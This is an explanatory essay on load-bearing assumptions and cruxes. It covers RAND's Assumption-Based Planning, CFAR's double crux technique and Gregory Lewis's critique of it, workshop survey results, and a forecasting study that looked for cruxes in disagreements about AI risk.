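# Load-Bearing Assumptions: Finding the Beliefs an Argument or Plan Rests On

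## What "load-bearing" means and where the term was first worked out

A load-bearing wall holds up another part of a building. The Welsh Government's *Load-bearing walls* lists the roof, a wall on the floor above and the floor joists as the most common loads, and mentions less obvious ones, such as a beam put in to support a chimney stack after the part below was removed. A wall that only divides two rooms may look the same from inside the room, but a builder can knock it down. If the wall carries the joists, the builder has to put in another support first or the floor will come down.

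A load-bearing assumption is a premise that, if false, would make an argument's conclusion fail or force a plan to change. The phrase was a technical term at RAND, a nonprofit American research institute, by 2002. It is now common on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss reasoning and the risks of advanced AI. The idea is appealing because someone who can find the few premises a long argument depends on can check those and leave the rest alone.

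People use "load-bearing" in three senses and don't always say which one they mean. They may mean that the conclusion no longer follows without the premise, that anyone who gave up the premise would become much less confident of the conclusion, or that a different plan would be best if the premise were false.

Suppose a mayor has to decide whether to evacuate a riverside town. A gauge upstream reads five meters, and the river has flooded the town every time the gauge passed four, so it will probably flood the town tonight. If the gauge is broken, that argument fails. But farmers upstream also report fast-rising water, so the mayor's credence in a flood (the probability a person gives to a claim) falls only from 95% to 85%. The mayor would evacuate at anything above 20%, so the plan doesn't change. The argument depends on a working gauge, but the mayor's confidence and the evacuation plan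 barely do. Without the farmers' reports, the credence might have dropped to 40%, and the mayor would still evacuate.

The assumption that the road out of town is open has no bearing on whether the river will flood. But if a landslide has blocked the road, the evacuation plan is useless and the mayor should be sending people to high ground on foot.

The sensitivity of a conclusion or plan to a premise is how much it changes when someone assumes the premise is false, and this is a matter of degree. A conclusion can still be true when one of its premises is false. For example, a town may flood as predicted even if the gauge behind the prediction was broken.

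### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND was interested in plans. James Dewar's 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning* traces the method of that name to 1987, when Dewar and a colleague, Morlie Levin, were working on a strategic planning problem for the U.S. Army. The Army was trying to think about its doctrine up to thirty years ahead, and its planners did so by extending current trends into a likely future. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in a RAND report with the same main title, accepted that this is reasonable while the world is stable. But they argued that in times of great change no single future is very likely, and a plan for one particular future may be badly wrong. They proposed to start from something planners can know, the assumptions behind their existing plan.

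The method is therefore more a way to check an existing plan than to write one. In the book's second chapter, *A taxonomy of assumptions* (2002), Dewar also uses "assumption" more narrowly than a philosopher would, restricting it to judgments about "some characteristic of the future" that underlie an organization's plans.

Dewar first illustrates the method's five steps with a Friday evening dinner for two on the patio of a nice restaurant.

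The planner begins by listing the assumptions: both people are free on Friday, the restaurant has a patio table, the weather will be warm and dry, the traffic will be tolerable, and there is enough money to pay. Even a small plan has many assumptions, and Dewar expects the plans of an international alliance to have hundreds.

Next the planner picks out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is vulnerable if events could plausibly prove it false within the period the plan covers. If the dinner is for one special guest, the assumption that the guest is free is plainly load-bearing. It may also be very vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but probably isn't if it's for a spouse's birthday.

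The third step is to choose signposts, which are observable events or thresholds that show an assumption is failing. If the guest declines the invitation, the planner needs a new plan. A morning forecast of evening rain is a signpost for the assumption about the weather, and it comes early enough for the planner to move the dinner indoors or to another day. Dewar and colleagues wanted signposts to be unambiguous, and they worried that a military adversary might produce one on purpose to mislead.

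Fourth come shaping actions, which the planner takes to keep an assumption true. Nobody can do much about the weather, but phoning ahead for a reservation makes it more likely that a table will be available, and checking the gas in the car makes it more likely that the planner will arrive on time.

The last step is to find hedging actions, which prepare for an assumption to fail anyway. Suppose the car has been acting up. The planner imagines it breaking down at home and asks a neighbor today about borrowing theirs on Friday, which would still get the couple to dinner. Then the planner imagines it breaking down on the road and joins an auto club. Taking the car to the repair shop would instead be a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely.

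Dewar finds hedging actions harder to think of than shaping actions. The 1993 report explains that to find a hedging action, planners have to treat a possible failure as if it were certain and plan again from there. Dewar and colleagues recommend inventing a plausible world in which the assumption has failed and exploring what the organization would do in it. These scenarios have a practical advantage over those written by outside consultants because each starts from a broken assumption in the organization's own plan, so its relevance is clear from the start.

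Planners don't have to follow all the steps in numbered order. Once they know which assumptions matter and which are vulnerable, they can work on signposts, shaping and hedging in any order, or all at once. They still can't guard against every failure; Dewar's list for the dinner, for example, includes a mudslide, a strike by the kitchen crew and a meteorite.

### Why load and vulnerability are separate questions

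The dinner depends on the guest coming just as much on a birthday as on a first date, but the two occasions differ in how easily events could upset the assumption that the guest will come. A planner who understands the plan can judge an assumption's load by asking what would happen to the plan if the assumption were false. Judging its vulnerability takes knowledge of the world, because the planner has to ask what could make it false.

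A plan can depend heavily on an assumption that is very unlikely to fail, and the reverse is also possible. Almost any plan would collapse if the sun failed to rise tomorrow, but that is so unlikely that nobody needs a signpost for it. Heavy traffic on a Friday is quite likely, but if the restaurant will hold the table for twenty minutes, very little depends on the roads being clear. Dewar thinks most of the assumptions in a significant plan can be set aside for one of these two reasons, which makes a list of dozens or hundreds manageable.

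The 1993 report gives a procedure for judging whether an assumption is vulnerable. Planners first fix a time horizon, the furthest date the plan has to cover. Then they look for "elements of change", which are events or conditions that differ from today, could plausibly come about before that date, and bear on the organization. An assumption is vulnerable if one of these would violate it. Dewar and colleagues insist that elements of change are not predictions, so planners do not need to give them probabilities. This avoids arguments over numbers nobody can know. But the result then depends on what the planners find plausible, so the procedure will not correct a blind spot they all share.

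### The assumptions nobody states

Dewar worries most about the assumptions that never reach the list. The planner of the dinner may take it for granted that the guest will love the restaurant's seafood menu, and the evening will be a disaster if the guest is allergic to seafood. A planner who notices this assumption can easily deal with it by asking about seafood when inviting the guest. Once planners have noticed an assumption and written it down, they can watch it, protect it or hedge against it.

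Dewar describes several ways in which assumptions get overlooked. Some are buried among trivial ones, such as the belief that people will still buy electrical products. Others are created by the plan itself. Dewar imagines a manufacturer whose competitor is about to make the same product at lower cost. The manufacturer responds by rebuilding its own production in a novel way, which stretches its finances so that it now relies on stable interest rates for three years. The original analysis of threats did not include that assumption, because it did not exist until there was a strategy. Assumptions can also be lost when an organization carries out a good plan successfully. The reasons for the plan become part of standard procedure, and eventually they are so widely accepted that nobody can challenge them.

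One remedy is to show the list to an outsider with the caveat "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." The outsider will often add an assumption so obvious to the planners that they didn't write it down. Dewar reports that some of the most critical implicit assumptions turned up this way.

### From "important" to "load-bearing"

The 2002 book uses "load-bearing" for the assumptions that the 1993 report called "important". Dewar notes the change in a footnote to the opening chapter and explains the reasoning in the next chapter.

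The two definitions cover slightly different assumptions. The 1993 report calls an assumption important if "its negation would lead to significant changes" in an organization's operations or plans. The 2002 definition of load-bearing assumptions is those "upon which the success of the plan most heavily rests". Suppose an army's plans assume that a neighboring country will stay hostile. If the neighbor became friendly, the army would change its plans a great deal, so the assumption is important by the 1993 definition. But it would be odd to say that the army's success rests on the hostility. The 1993 report allows for welcome failures like this one, and its shaping actions include steps to make an assumption fail as well as steps to keep it from failing.

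The older test is probably more useful because it gives a planner something definite to do: suppose the assumption is false and see what changes. The newer word, "load-bearing", has the advantage of prompting people to ask what rests on the assumption, whereas they can call an assumption important without having anything further in mind.

### How well the method has worked

By 2002 planners had applied the method in all four main U.S. military services, in at least two foreign militaries, and in organizations from a small nonprofit to a Fortune 100 company. Dewar reports that a typical application turns up at least one or two implicit assumptions that are load-bearing and vulnerable, and describes two cases.

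In 1987 Dewar's team examined a proposed Army doctrine and found an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. The assumption was reasonable at the time, though far from certain. The finding led to changes in the doctrine, which then dealt explicitly with the importance of keeping the lead. The assumption has since become more secure.

The other case is a manufacturing company whose plans in late 2000 appeared to assume that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was surprised when Dewar's team pointed this out, and agreed that it would be prudent to think through a couple of downturns. The market turned before the company could do so properly. Dewar judged that the company was neither entirely prepared nor entirely surprised.

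Both cases are good evidence that the method finds assumptions competent planners had missed. They are much weaker evidence that finding them leads to better results. The Army changed its doctrine, but the assumption held, so the change was never tested. At the manufacturer, the assumption failed before the company had acted on the warning. Both accounts also come from the method's developer.

Dewar concedes that it is hard to measure directly how many surprises the method has prevented. In the 1993 report, he and his colleagues went further, arguing that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works, and that following a single plan over the years can't either unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They settled for asking whether planners find the method useful, and by that measure they called it a success. Many planning methods would probably meet this modest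 standard.

### The word in wider use

Dewar's method has reached at least one of the online communities where the phrase is now common. The EA Forum is the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. A post there, *How to think about an uncertain future* (weeatquince, 2020), described Assumption-Based Planning as one of several tools that RAND and the U.S. military had developed for situations of high uncertainty. The post urged people who work on the long-term future to rely less on expected value calculations, which multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add up the results. So some readers of the forum have known where the technical term comes from since 2020 at the latest. This is no reason to think the wider habit came from RAND, because the metaphor is obvious and people could easily have thought of it many times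 over.

The everyday use is looser than Dewar's. Writers on LessWrong apply the word to unstated steps in an argument and to beliefs that support a person's sense of who they are. It often appears near "crux", the local word for a belief that, if changed, would change a person's mind about the question in dispute. On The Motte, a discussion forum with roots in the same community, *Small-Scale Question Sunday for December 21, 2025* (2025) includes a question about readers' "load-bearing beliefs", meaning those that would bring down their whole worldview if disproved. The podcaster Eric Weinstein has talked since at least 2017 of "load-bearing fictions", which The Portal Wiki's *Load-Bearing Fictions* explains as beliefs that may be partly false and yet help to keep a society stable. That stability depends on people believing the fictions, whether or not they are true. Dewar's planners instead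 needed their assumptions to be true, because a patio dinner depends on the actual weather.

In 2026 the word also became a joke about AI. Users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, widely complained that it called everything load-bearing. Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, cites a single user's count, in which the rate rose from 0.5 to 12 uses for every 10,000 words between two versions of the model, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng gives "load-bearing" as a typical expression of "Claudish" and reports that people in tech, Deng included, have begun to pick up some of the expressions that Claude often uses. Jadhav objects that a metaphor applied to everything no longer distinguishes anything. Used that way, "load-bearing" means little more than "important", and it lacks the test that Dewar and colleagues attached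 to "important" in 1993.

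## The view that a few beliefs decide most positions: cruxes and double crux

A belief is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their mind about the question in dispute. The people who developed the idea think that most positions depend on one or a few cruxes, and that people can usually find them if they know how to look.

Much of this work happened at the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien, then an instructor there, wrote CFAR's standard account of double crux, a technique for two people who disagree. They look for a double crux, which is a belief that they disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

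Sabien's example is whether middle school students should wear uniforms. The supporter thinks that students who all dress alike can't so easily judge each other by what their families can afford, so class matters less at school. The opponent thinks this is "optimistic bullshit". If each would change their mind about uniforms after changing their mind about this belief, the belief is a double crux.

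### The procedure, step by step

Suppose Maria wants her son's school to have uniforms and Tom, who teaches there, doesn't. CFAR's procedure has five steps.

The first step is to find a disagreement, and they already have one. The technique also covers cases where one person is 60% sure of something and the other is 90% sure, so they wouldn't need to hold opposite views.

Then they make the disagreement concrete. "Uniforms make students feel better about themselves" is too vague to check, so they agree to discuss whether this school should require uniforms next year, and they agree on what they would count as bullying. Eli Tyre, who has taught the technique more than anyone else at CFAR, estimates in *Some things I think about Double Crux and related topics* that about half of disagreements disappear at this step.

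In the third step, the search, Maria and Tom each write down their own cruxes before hearing the other's, then compare lists. Maria writes that she would drop the idea if uniforms didn't prevent bullying. Tom dislikes the cost and the fuss, but he would put up with both if uniforms did prevent bullying.

Next they check whether bullying really is a crux for each of them. Maria imagines reading a good study that finds uniforms have no effect on bullying. If she would still want uniforms, perhaps because they save her an argument every morning, then bullying wasn't her crux and they have to keep looking. Tom does the same with a study that finds a large effect.

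Finally, they repeat the process with "uniforms prevent bullying" as the new disagreement, and keep going until they reach a claim they can look up or test.

Maria and Tom can succeed at this without agreeing about uniforms. Sabien writes in *Double Crux*, a later version for CFAR's handbook, that two people have won when they agree to the same if-then statements. Maria and Tom would agree that if uniforms prevent bullying, the school should have them, and that if they don't, it shouldn't. Tom supplied the first statement by saying what would win him over, and Maria supplied the second by saying what would make her give up her position. Each can easily accept the other's statement because it fits what they already believe.

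This counts as success because Tom and Maria now both know which evidence would settle the matter, even if nobody has collected it yet. When Tom had only said that he opposed uniforms, Maria couldn't know which facts would matter to him, and she might have spent an hour disproving something he didn't care about. Other people can also work on a crux once someone has stated it. The Unjournal's *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer* lists about 39 posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum that state a crux or something similar, in the hope of matching them with academic research.

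Ordinary arguments give people a reason to hide this information. Sabien describes a debater who hides the true crux among eleven supporting points and hopes the opponent will waste time on the others. People know the structure of their own beliefs much better than an opponent does, so two people who both want the truth can save a lot of effort by telling each other which beliefs their positions depend on.

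Tyre no longer endorses following the five steps in order. In Tyre's experience, double cruxes seldom come from comparing lists. They usually appear when one person makes a point and the other checks whether it would change their mind. Tyre's *The Basic Double Crux pattern* reduces the technique to four moves that a third person can guide, and illustrates them with an intentionally silly dispute about tea. Barbra thinks nobody should drink tea because it causes cancer. The facilitator repeats the point back to check that they understood it, then asks Barbra whether tea would be fine if it didn't cause cancer. Barbra says yes, so the cancer claim is Barbra's crux. The facilitator then asks Alex, who loves tea, whether it causes cancer. Alex says no, but admits that if it did, people shouldn't drink it.

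Real conversations are slower, and Tyre prefers to set aside at least four hours for one. They can also produce a double crux that doesn't help. One participant in a practice session reported a dispute about whether advertising does more harm than good, where the double crux was how bad the harms were. Both people would have changed their minds over it, but it did little more than restate the original question.

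### How people look for their own cruxes

Asking people why they believe something doesn't always reveal the crux, because they may give a reason that has little to do with their belief. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky describes people who rejected his ideas about superintelligent AI and explained that he had no PhD. The same people didn't object to the missing PhD when the subject was human rationality. Yudkowsky suspected that they had rejected the ideas at once, because the ideas sounded like science fiction or a doomsday cult, and had looked for a justification only when asked. He thought that if he had a PhD, they would have objected to his lack of tenure instead.

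Eric Drexler, an early advocate of molecular nanotechnology, heard similar complaints and spent six years writing up the technical details and earning a doctorate. Yudkowsky had never heard of any critics changing their minds as a result. This is weak evidence, since some may have done so quietly, but it is a familiar experience to answer one objection and then hear a new one.

Yudkowsky uses "true" reason to mean whatever decided the matter when the person first rejected the idea. This isn't quite the same as a crux. Tom may have turned against uniforms at twelve because his own was itchy, but his crux today might be bullying, the only issue that would change his mind.

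Logan Riggs's *Finding Cruxes* (2019) therefore adds a second question: if that reason turned out to be false, would you still be just as confident? In the comments, Riggs imagines someone who watches ghost shows and reads ghost stories on the internet, but believes in ghosts mostly because of seeing a ghostly girl at the foot of the bed. Disproving the internet stories would hardly affect this person's belief, but learning about sleep paralysis might. A commenter found it strange to distrust people's answers about why they believe something yet trust their predictions about what would change their minds. The objection is fair, and the second question probably works best for ruling out reasons that plainly don't matter.

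Sabien suggests other ways to look for a crux when asking "why?" doesn't reveal one. People can describe the better world they expect if they get their way. Maria might picture the school a year after it brings in uniforms and notice that she keeps imagining her son being left alone at lunch. She can also make a bold claim out loud, such as that uniforms would halve bullying, and see whether she believes it. Narrow questions are easier than broad ones, so a team that can't decide whether research matters more than advertising might ask how to split its next $10,000.

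*Finding Cruxes: Help Reality Punch You In the Face*, a LessWrong guide, recommends practicing alone on your own plans before trying double crux with someone else. A person examining their own plan has no argument to win and will eventually find out if the plan was bad. The guide suggests thinking of at least three alternatives and then asking extreme questions, such as whether you would still build a tool if you knew nobody would use it. If you wouldn't, but 20,000 users would clearly make it worthwhile, the guide suggests trying numbers in between until the decision becomes unclear. This is close to the test in RAND's 1993 report, but it also shows roughly how false the assumption would have to be to change the decision.

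### Why so much might depend on so little

Most people can give several reasons for anything they care about, but a single belief may still decide their position. Sabien argues that most people usually switch from disbelief to belief fairly suddenly, without carefully weighing evidence, then reinterpret what they already knew and collect further reasons. They also have an incentive to keep collecting, because a list of twenty reasons impresses others even when nineteen are bad. If Sabien is right, the length of the list is very weak evidence of how many beliefs the position depends on.

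Tyre has a different argument, which applies even to people who have weighed the evidence well. Tyre has many reasons to believe that falling objects accelerate at about 9.8 meters per second squared, including textbooks, high school experiments and a general trust in science. If Tyre learned that they were on the moon, the textbooks would still be right and the experiments would still have happened, but none of these reasons would be relevant any more, because they all depended on an unnoticed belief about being on Earth. Tyre thinks many stubborn disagreements have this form. The two people accept much the same evidence but disagree about which of it matters, because they differ on an underlying belief of this kind.

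Such a belief is hard to find because the person who holds it takes it for granted. One sign of it is that the other person is astonished to hear it. In a real conversation about open borders, one person was amazed that the other expected almost as many people to immigrate to the United States under open borders as under existing policy. This was a double crux, and the pair resolved it with published statistics and a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from approximate figures). Arguments about how immigration affects wages would have been irrelevant to someone who expected hardly any additional immigrants.

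Another sign is that someone concedes a powerful argument but keeps the same position. Tyre gives the lightly fictionalized case of a person who agrees with every warning about climate change but still doesn't care about cutting emissions, because they expect things to get so bad that only geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) can help.

One public example is the debate over how fast AI will advance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to start improving itself within about ten years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to two researchers who expect slower change and have many arguments about what AI won't be able to do. The group's main answer is that self-improvement would make AI so capable that none of those limits would matter. The slower forecasts might still be sound for AI that doesn't improve itself.

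Tyre also offers a statistical argument for cruxes. Suppose Alice and Bob each rest their opinion on the same 50 considerations, and each consideration is equally likely to lean either way, independently of the rest. The chance that Alice judges at least 35 to lean her way is about 1 in 300. The chance that she does and Bob also judges at least 35 to lean his way is about 1 in 90,000. So if two people disagree this thoroughly, each person's judgments probably aren't independent of one another, and something is pushing many of them in the same direction. Tyre calls this the "generating belief" and says it is the crux.

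The first part of this argument is convincing for strong disagreements, though two people whose considerations split 26 to 24 in opposite directions could disagree mildly without any common cause. The last part is less convincing. Alice's judgments might lean one way because of a cautious temperament or the newspaper she reads, and she couldn't abandon either the way she could abandon a belief about immigration figures. The examples show that hidden cruxes exist but not that they are common, and the critic Gregory Lewis doubts that they are.

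Sabien and Tyre both allow more than one crux. Tyre's *A taxonomy of Cruxes* describes someone who would quit a job to start a business only if the new work would be more fulfilling and the family wouldn't suffer financially. The two beliefs together are a crux because neither would be enough alone. Tyre finds that pairs like this are common but is suspicious of long lists, because few people can keep ten conditions in mind at once. Someone who offers ten has probably missed an assumption that several of them share.

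### How a crux differs from a load-bearing assumption

A load-bearing assumption is defined relative to an argument or plan, whereas a crux is defined relative to a person and one of that person's beliefs, so two people can accept the same argument and have different cruxes. A double crux is a crux shared by two people who disagree.

A premise can be load-bearing in an argument without being a crux for anyone. The mayor's argument that the river would flood failed if the gauge was broken, but the farmers' reports would still have kept the mayor expecting a flood. The reverse can also happen. In another of Tyre's conversations about advertising, one man thought that it destroys value overall, and said he would change his mind if he learned that beer commercials don't destroy value. His opinion didn't rest on beer commercials, but they were the example he felt surest about, so being wrong about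 them would have made him less confident about the rest.

The difference matters most when both sides accept a premise. Suppose Maria's full argument is that rich students at the school bully poor ones over their clothes, and that uniforms would prevent this by hiding who is poor. Tom agrees about the cause of the bullying but thinks students would still recognize the poor ones by their shoes and phones. Whether uniforms would hide who is poor is a double crux, because Maria and Tom agree that the school should have uniforms if they would hide it and shouldn't if they wouldn't.

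They visit a similar school that has uniforms and find that students there really can't tell who is poor. Tom concedes, the parents pay for the uniforms, and the bullying continues, because the bullies had been picking on students for their accents.

Maria's whole argument depended on the premise that the bullying was about clothes. It was also a crux for her, because she would have dropped the idea if she had known about the accents. It couldn't be a double crux, because Tom believed it too, and learning that it was false would only have given him another reason to oppose uniforms. Even the if-then statements they agreed on were sound only if the premise was true. Maria might have put it on her list of cruxes, but when they compared lists, they would have crossed it off as something they didn't need to discuss.

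Two people who disagree always share many premises of this kind. Aikin and Talisse point out in *Deep Disagreements* that people can't disagree about whether birds fly unless they broadly agree on what flying is, which things are birds and which authorities to consult. Most of these shared premises are harmless, but double crux directs attention away from all of them, so the pair can easily overlook a mistake they have in common.

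*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) lists some premises that the two sides of the AI debate share. Both agree that nobody has solved alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They also agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems on its own, and the lack of a solution to alignment is a large part of the case for that. A double crux between the two sides would never test their shared belief that alignment is unsolved, so the challenge would have to come from someone outside both camps.

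## The view that support is spread over many considerations, and the evidence

Gregory Lewis, who posts on LessWrong as Thrasymachus, thinks that careful people rarely have a crux on a hard question, and that two people who disagree hardly ever share one. He thinks many considerations usually support a person's belief on such a question. A consideration is anything that raises or lowers confidence in a belief, whether or not the belief depends on it.

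One of Lewis's examples is the existence of God. Lewis is skeptical and finds the argument from evil persuasive (roughly, that a good and all-powerful God wouldn't allow so much suffering). But Lewis would expect to stay fairly skeptical even after learning that the argument doesn't work, because he has other reasons for doubt. A believer who came to accept the argument might also keep believing for other reasons. So the two could agree completely about the argument and still disagree about God.

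### How reasons combine

Suppose Tom can take either of two roads to the airport, and each is 80% likely to be open whether or not the other is. He fails to arrive only if both are closed. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so he has a 96% chance of arriving.

Now suppose there is only one road, and it crosses two bridges that are each 80% likely to be open. Tom needs both, so his chance is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

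If Tom hears on the radio that one of the two roads is closed, his chance falls from 96% to 80%. If he hears that one of the two bridges is closed, it falls from 64% to zero. He was as sure of each road as of each bridge, so he can't judge how much depends on a premise from his confidence in it, and has to know how it combines with the others.

Each of Lewis's considerations usually just makes the belief more likely, so losing one tends not to overturn it. If someone starts at even odds and finds four independent considerations that each double the odds, they end up at 16 to 1, or 94%. If one consideration turns out to be worthless, they are still at 8 to 1, or 89%, so none of the four is a crux.

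One commenter replied to Lewis that people can bundle many small pieces of evidence into a single claim, which will then be a crux. Lewis answered that many different combinations of smaller changes would shift the belief just as far, so the bundle doesn't give the pair one thing to discuss. This seems right, since the pair would still have to go through the four considerations separately.

Even when one person has a crux, the other may not share it. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, was doing good research. Lewis expected losing to bring a substantial change of mind, but Shulman might have lost and still thought well of the institute because of other evidence. If one person in five had a crux on some question, only about one pair in 25 would have a crux on each side, and the two cruxes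 would still have to match.

### The weakest crux

Lewis also proposed a way to check whether a supposed crux really is one. Let B be a belief and C a crux for it. On Lewis's reading, if C is false then B is false, so B can be true only when C is true as well. It follows that B can't be more probable than C:

P(B) ≤ P(C)

Suppose someone is 90% sure that raising taxes would be bad, and says the crux is that it would cause a recession. They put the chance of a recession at 60%. If the recession is a crux, they wouldn't think the tax rise was bad without one, so they should be at most 60% sure that it would be bad. Either they are too confident or they have other reasons to oppose the tax rise, in which case the recession isn't a crux.

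Someone whose belief rests on several cruxes can't be surer of the belief than of the weakest crux. They should usually be much less sure, because all the cruxes have to hold.

The rule is stricter than the usual definition of a crux, which only requires that the person would change their mind if the crux were false. Their confidence might fall from 90% to 40%, not to zero. If changing one's mind means dropping below 50%, someone who is 60% sure of a recession can be almost 80% sure that the tax rise would be bad (0.6 × 100% plus 0.4 × 50%). The 90% in Lewis's example is still too high, but 75% would be consistent, even though Lewis's rule would count it as a violation. It would be fairer to also ask people how confident they would be if the crux were false.

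Lewis predicted that at least a quarter of the cruxes people name would break the rule, and offered to bet on it at five to one in the other side's favor. The bet covered CFAR's alumni and any other careful reasoners CFAR thought knew how to find cruxes. Nobody in the discussion took the bet or reported trying the test, though one person negotiated over a different bet, about whether a CFAR study would show measurable benefits. The test needs only a list of beliefs, their cruxes and a probability for each.

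Lewis thinks even a genuine crux should worry the person who finds it. Experts often agree about which considerations matter and which side each one supports, and disagree mostly about how much weight to give them. Someone whose view of a controversial subject depends on one doubtful claim has probably given that claim too much weight. If two such people share a crux, they may settle it correctly and still end up further from the truth, because neither has looked at the rest of the evidence.

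Lewis prefers the way the best philosophers Lewis knows handle disagreement. Each person offers the considerations that most influence their view. They then rank these considerations by how much each would shift someone's confidence and how likely a conversation is to change anyone's mind about it. They move down the list when the next item looks more promising. A consideration can be worth discussing even if it matters to only one of them.

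A real double crux can rank near the bottom. For example, a utilitarian, who judges actions by their effects on well-being, may disagree about euthanasia with someone who thinks certain actions are wrong whatever their effects. Their moral theories are often a double crux, but neither is likely to abandon a theory in one conversation, so they discuss something else. Lewis's evidence that this approach works better than the double crux method is personal observation of private conversations, and Lewis admits that others may reasonably hesitate to rely on it.

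### The replies from CFAR

Eli Tyre broadly agreed with Lewis but disagreed about how common cruxes are. In Tyre's experience, people can trace a dispute to a single consideration more often than one might expect, especially when they have similar goals and are deciding what to do. This can happen even when they have many reasons, because the reasons may all depend on the same unnoticed belief, as in Tyre's moon example. Similarly, the 96% in the example of Tom's drive was correct only because nothing could close both roads at once, which might not be true if both roads began on the far side of the same bridge.

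Duncan Sabien accepted that a careful person's beliefs might look the way Lewis described, but thought most people's don't. So Sabien expected the average LessWrong reader, who tries hard to weigh evidence, to get less out of double crux than the average workshop participant. If that is right, Lewis and Sabien were partly describing different people.

Dan Keys, also of CFAR, thought that a typical belief has many cruxes. Keys imagined Ron, who wants Britain to raise its top tax rate. Ron would change his mind if he decided that inequality wasn't too high, that the increase would badly damage the economy, or that extra government spending was worthless. Lewis replied that a sensible Ron might give up any one of these beliefs and still favor the tax for other reasons. Lewis also pointed out that Sabien usually expected one crux and Keys several, a difference that affects whether people should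 keep looking after they find the first.

Keys also treated being a crux as a matter of degree. On this view, a fall in confidence from 90% to 60% is a smaller change of mind than a fall to 10%, but a larger one than a fall to 85%. Another defender of the technique said that someone with twelve reasons to order pizza, none of them decisive, can still ask which one would change the odds most. Lewis thought this was good advice but saw no need for a new word, because people already talk about important considerations.

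At this point, the two sides agree that people should look for the premises to which their beliefs are most sensitive. They disagree only about how often one premise matters far more than the others, which is a factual question.

### What workshop participants reported

CFAR had some data on this. In its double crux class, participants paired off, found something they disagreed about and tried the technique for about 20 minutes, with a few staff members on hand to help. They then filled in a short questionnaire. Keys reported the results for 124 people:

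- 49% answered "yes" when asked whether they had found a double crux. The other options were "no", "sort of" and "almost".
- They rated the value of the conversation at 7.82 out of 10 on average. The average was 8.08 among the 61 people who said they had found a double crux and 7.56 among the 63 who hadn't.
- They rated how easy it was to find an interesting disagreement at 6.96 out of 10. The 86 people who found it easy (7 or higher) gave the conversation 8.14, and the other 38 gave it 7.08.

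Sabien had said that double crux would be highly valuable if people could find double cruxes in 40% to 70% of disagreements, and that CFAR should probably stop investigating it if the figure was between 10% and 25%. The 49% is in the higher range. But the participants chose what to argue about, and they had just come from a class about double cruxes, so they probably chose disagreements that suited the technique. Nobody checked their answers with anything like Lewis's rule. People's ratings of the conversation differed by about half a point depending on whether they found a double crux, and by about one point depending on whether they found a disagreement easily.

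CFAR also ran an informal comparison at one workshop. Tyre and Lauren Lee taught double crux to half the participants, while Sabien talked with the other half about how conversations go wrong and what a good one needs. The double crux group did noticeably better when they later tried to resolve disagreements. But nobody had told Sabien's group to turn their disagreements into specific predictions, and Sabien thought this might explain much of the difference.

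Lewis gave almost no weight to any of this evidence. The people judging the technique had developed it, and CFAR's income and reputation depended on its success. Participants had often paid thousands of dollars to attend, which gave them a reason to think the money was well spent, and they may have rated the classes highly because they liked the people there. Lewis compared CFAR to a chiropractor who sincerely reports seeing patients get better. CFAR's staff teach people about bias, so they should know that sincerity isn't enough to make such reports reliable.

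This is a strong objection to the ratings. It's a little weaker against the 49%, because people can probably report more reliably whether they found a double crux than whether an hour they paid for was valuable. Still, the figure is very weak evidence about hard questions that people have argued over for years.

### Looking for cruxes about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, ran a more careful search in April and May 2023. It brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Half were "concerned" experts, and the other half were "skeptics", mostly superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions).

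The participants worked on the question for eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas, of which 33 became questions for quick forecasts and a few received closer study.

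In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, the median skeptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because of new attention to AI from policymakers and the public, not because of anything they had heard from the skeptics. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem, since each side could summarize the other's best arguments well. A journal version of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

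People who work with their opponents sometimes change their beliefs more than this. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had done joint research with someone they disagreed with reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, and a before-and-after forecast could easily miss that progress.

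Rosenberg and colleagues scored each possible crux by how much a person should expect the answer to change their forecast. For example, take someone who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe. They think there is a 20% chance that a certain event will happen by 2030. If it happens, their forecast will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, it will rise to 29.7%. The two possible forecasts have to average out to the present one, and they do:

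0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

So the forecast has a 20% chance of moving by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of moving by 4.7, an average of about 7.5 points. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would move it by 37.5 points on average. The researchers used a logarithmic scale instead of points, because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. On that scale, this question is worth about 5% as much as the oracle.

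The example represents the best question for a typical concerned participant. The typical skeptic's best question was worth about 10% of the oracle. A related project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (2024), drew on interviews with 24 people to find better questions. The questions that would be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites, so searching deliberately helps. But the best question in the project reached only 6.34% of the maximum.

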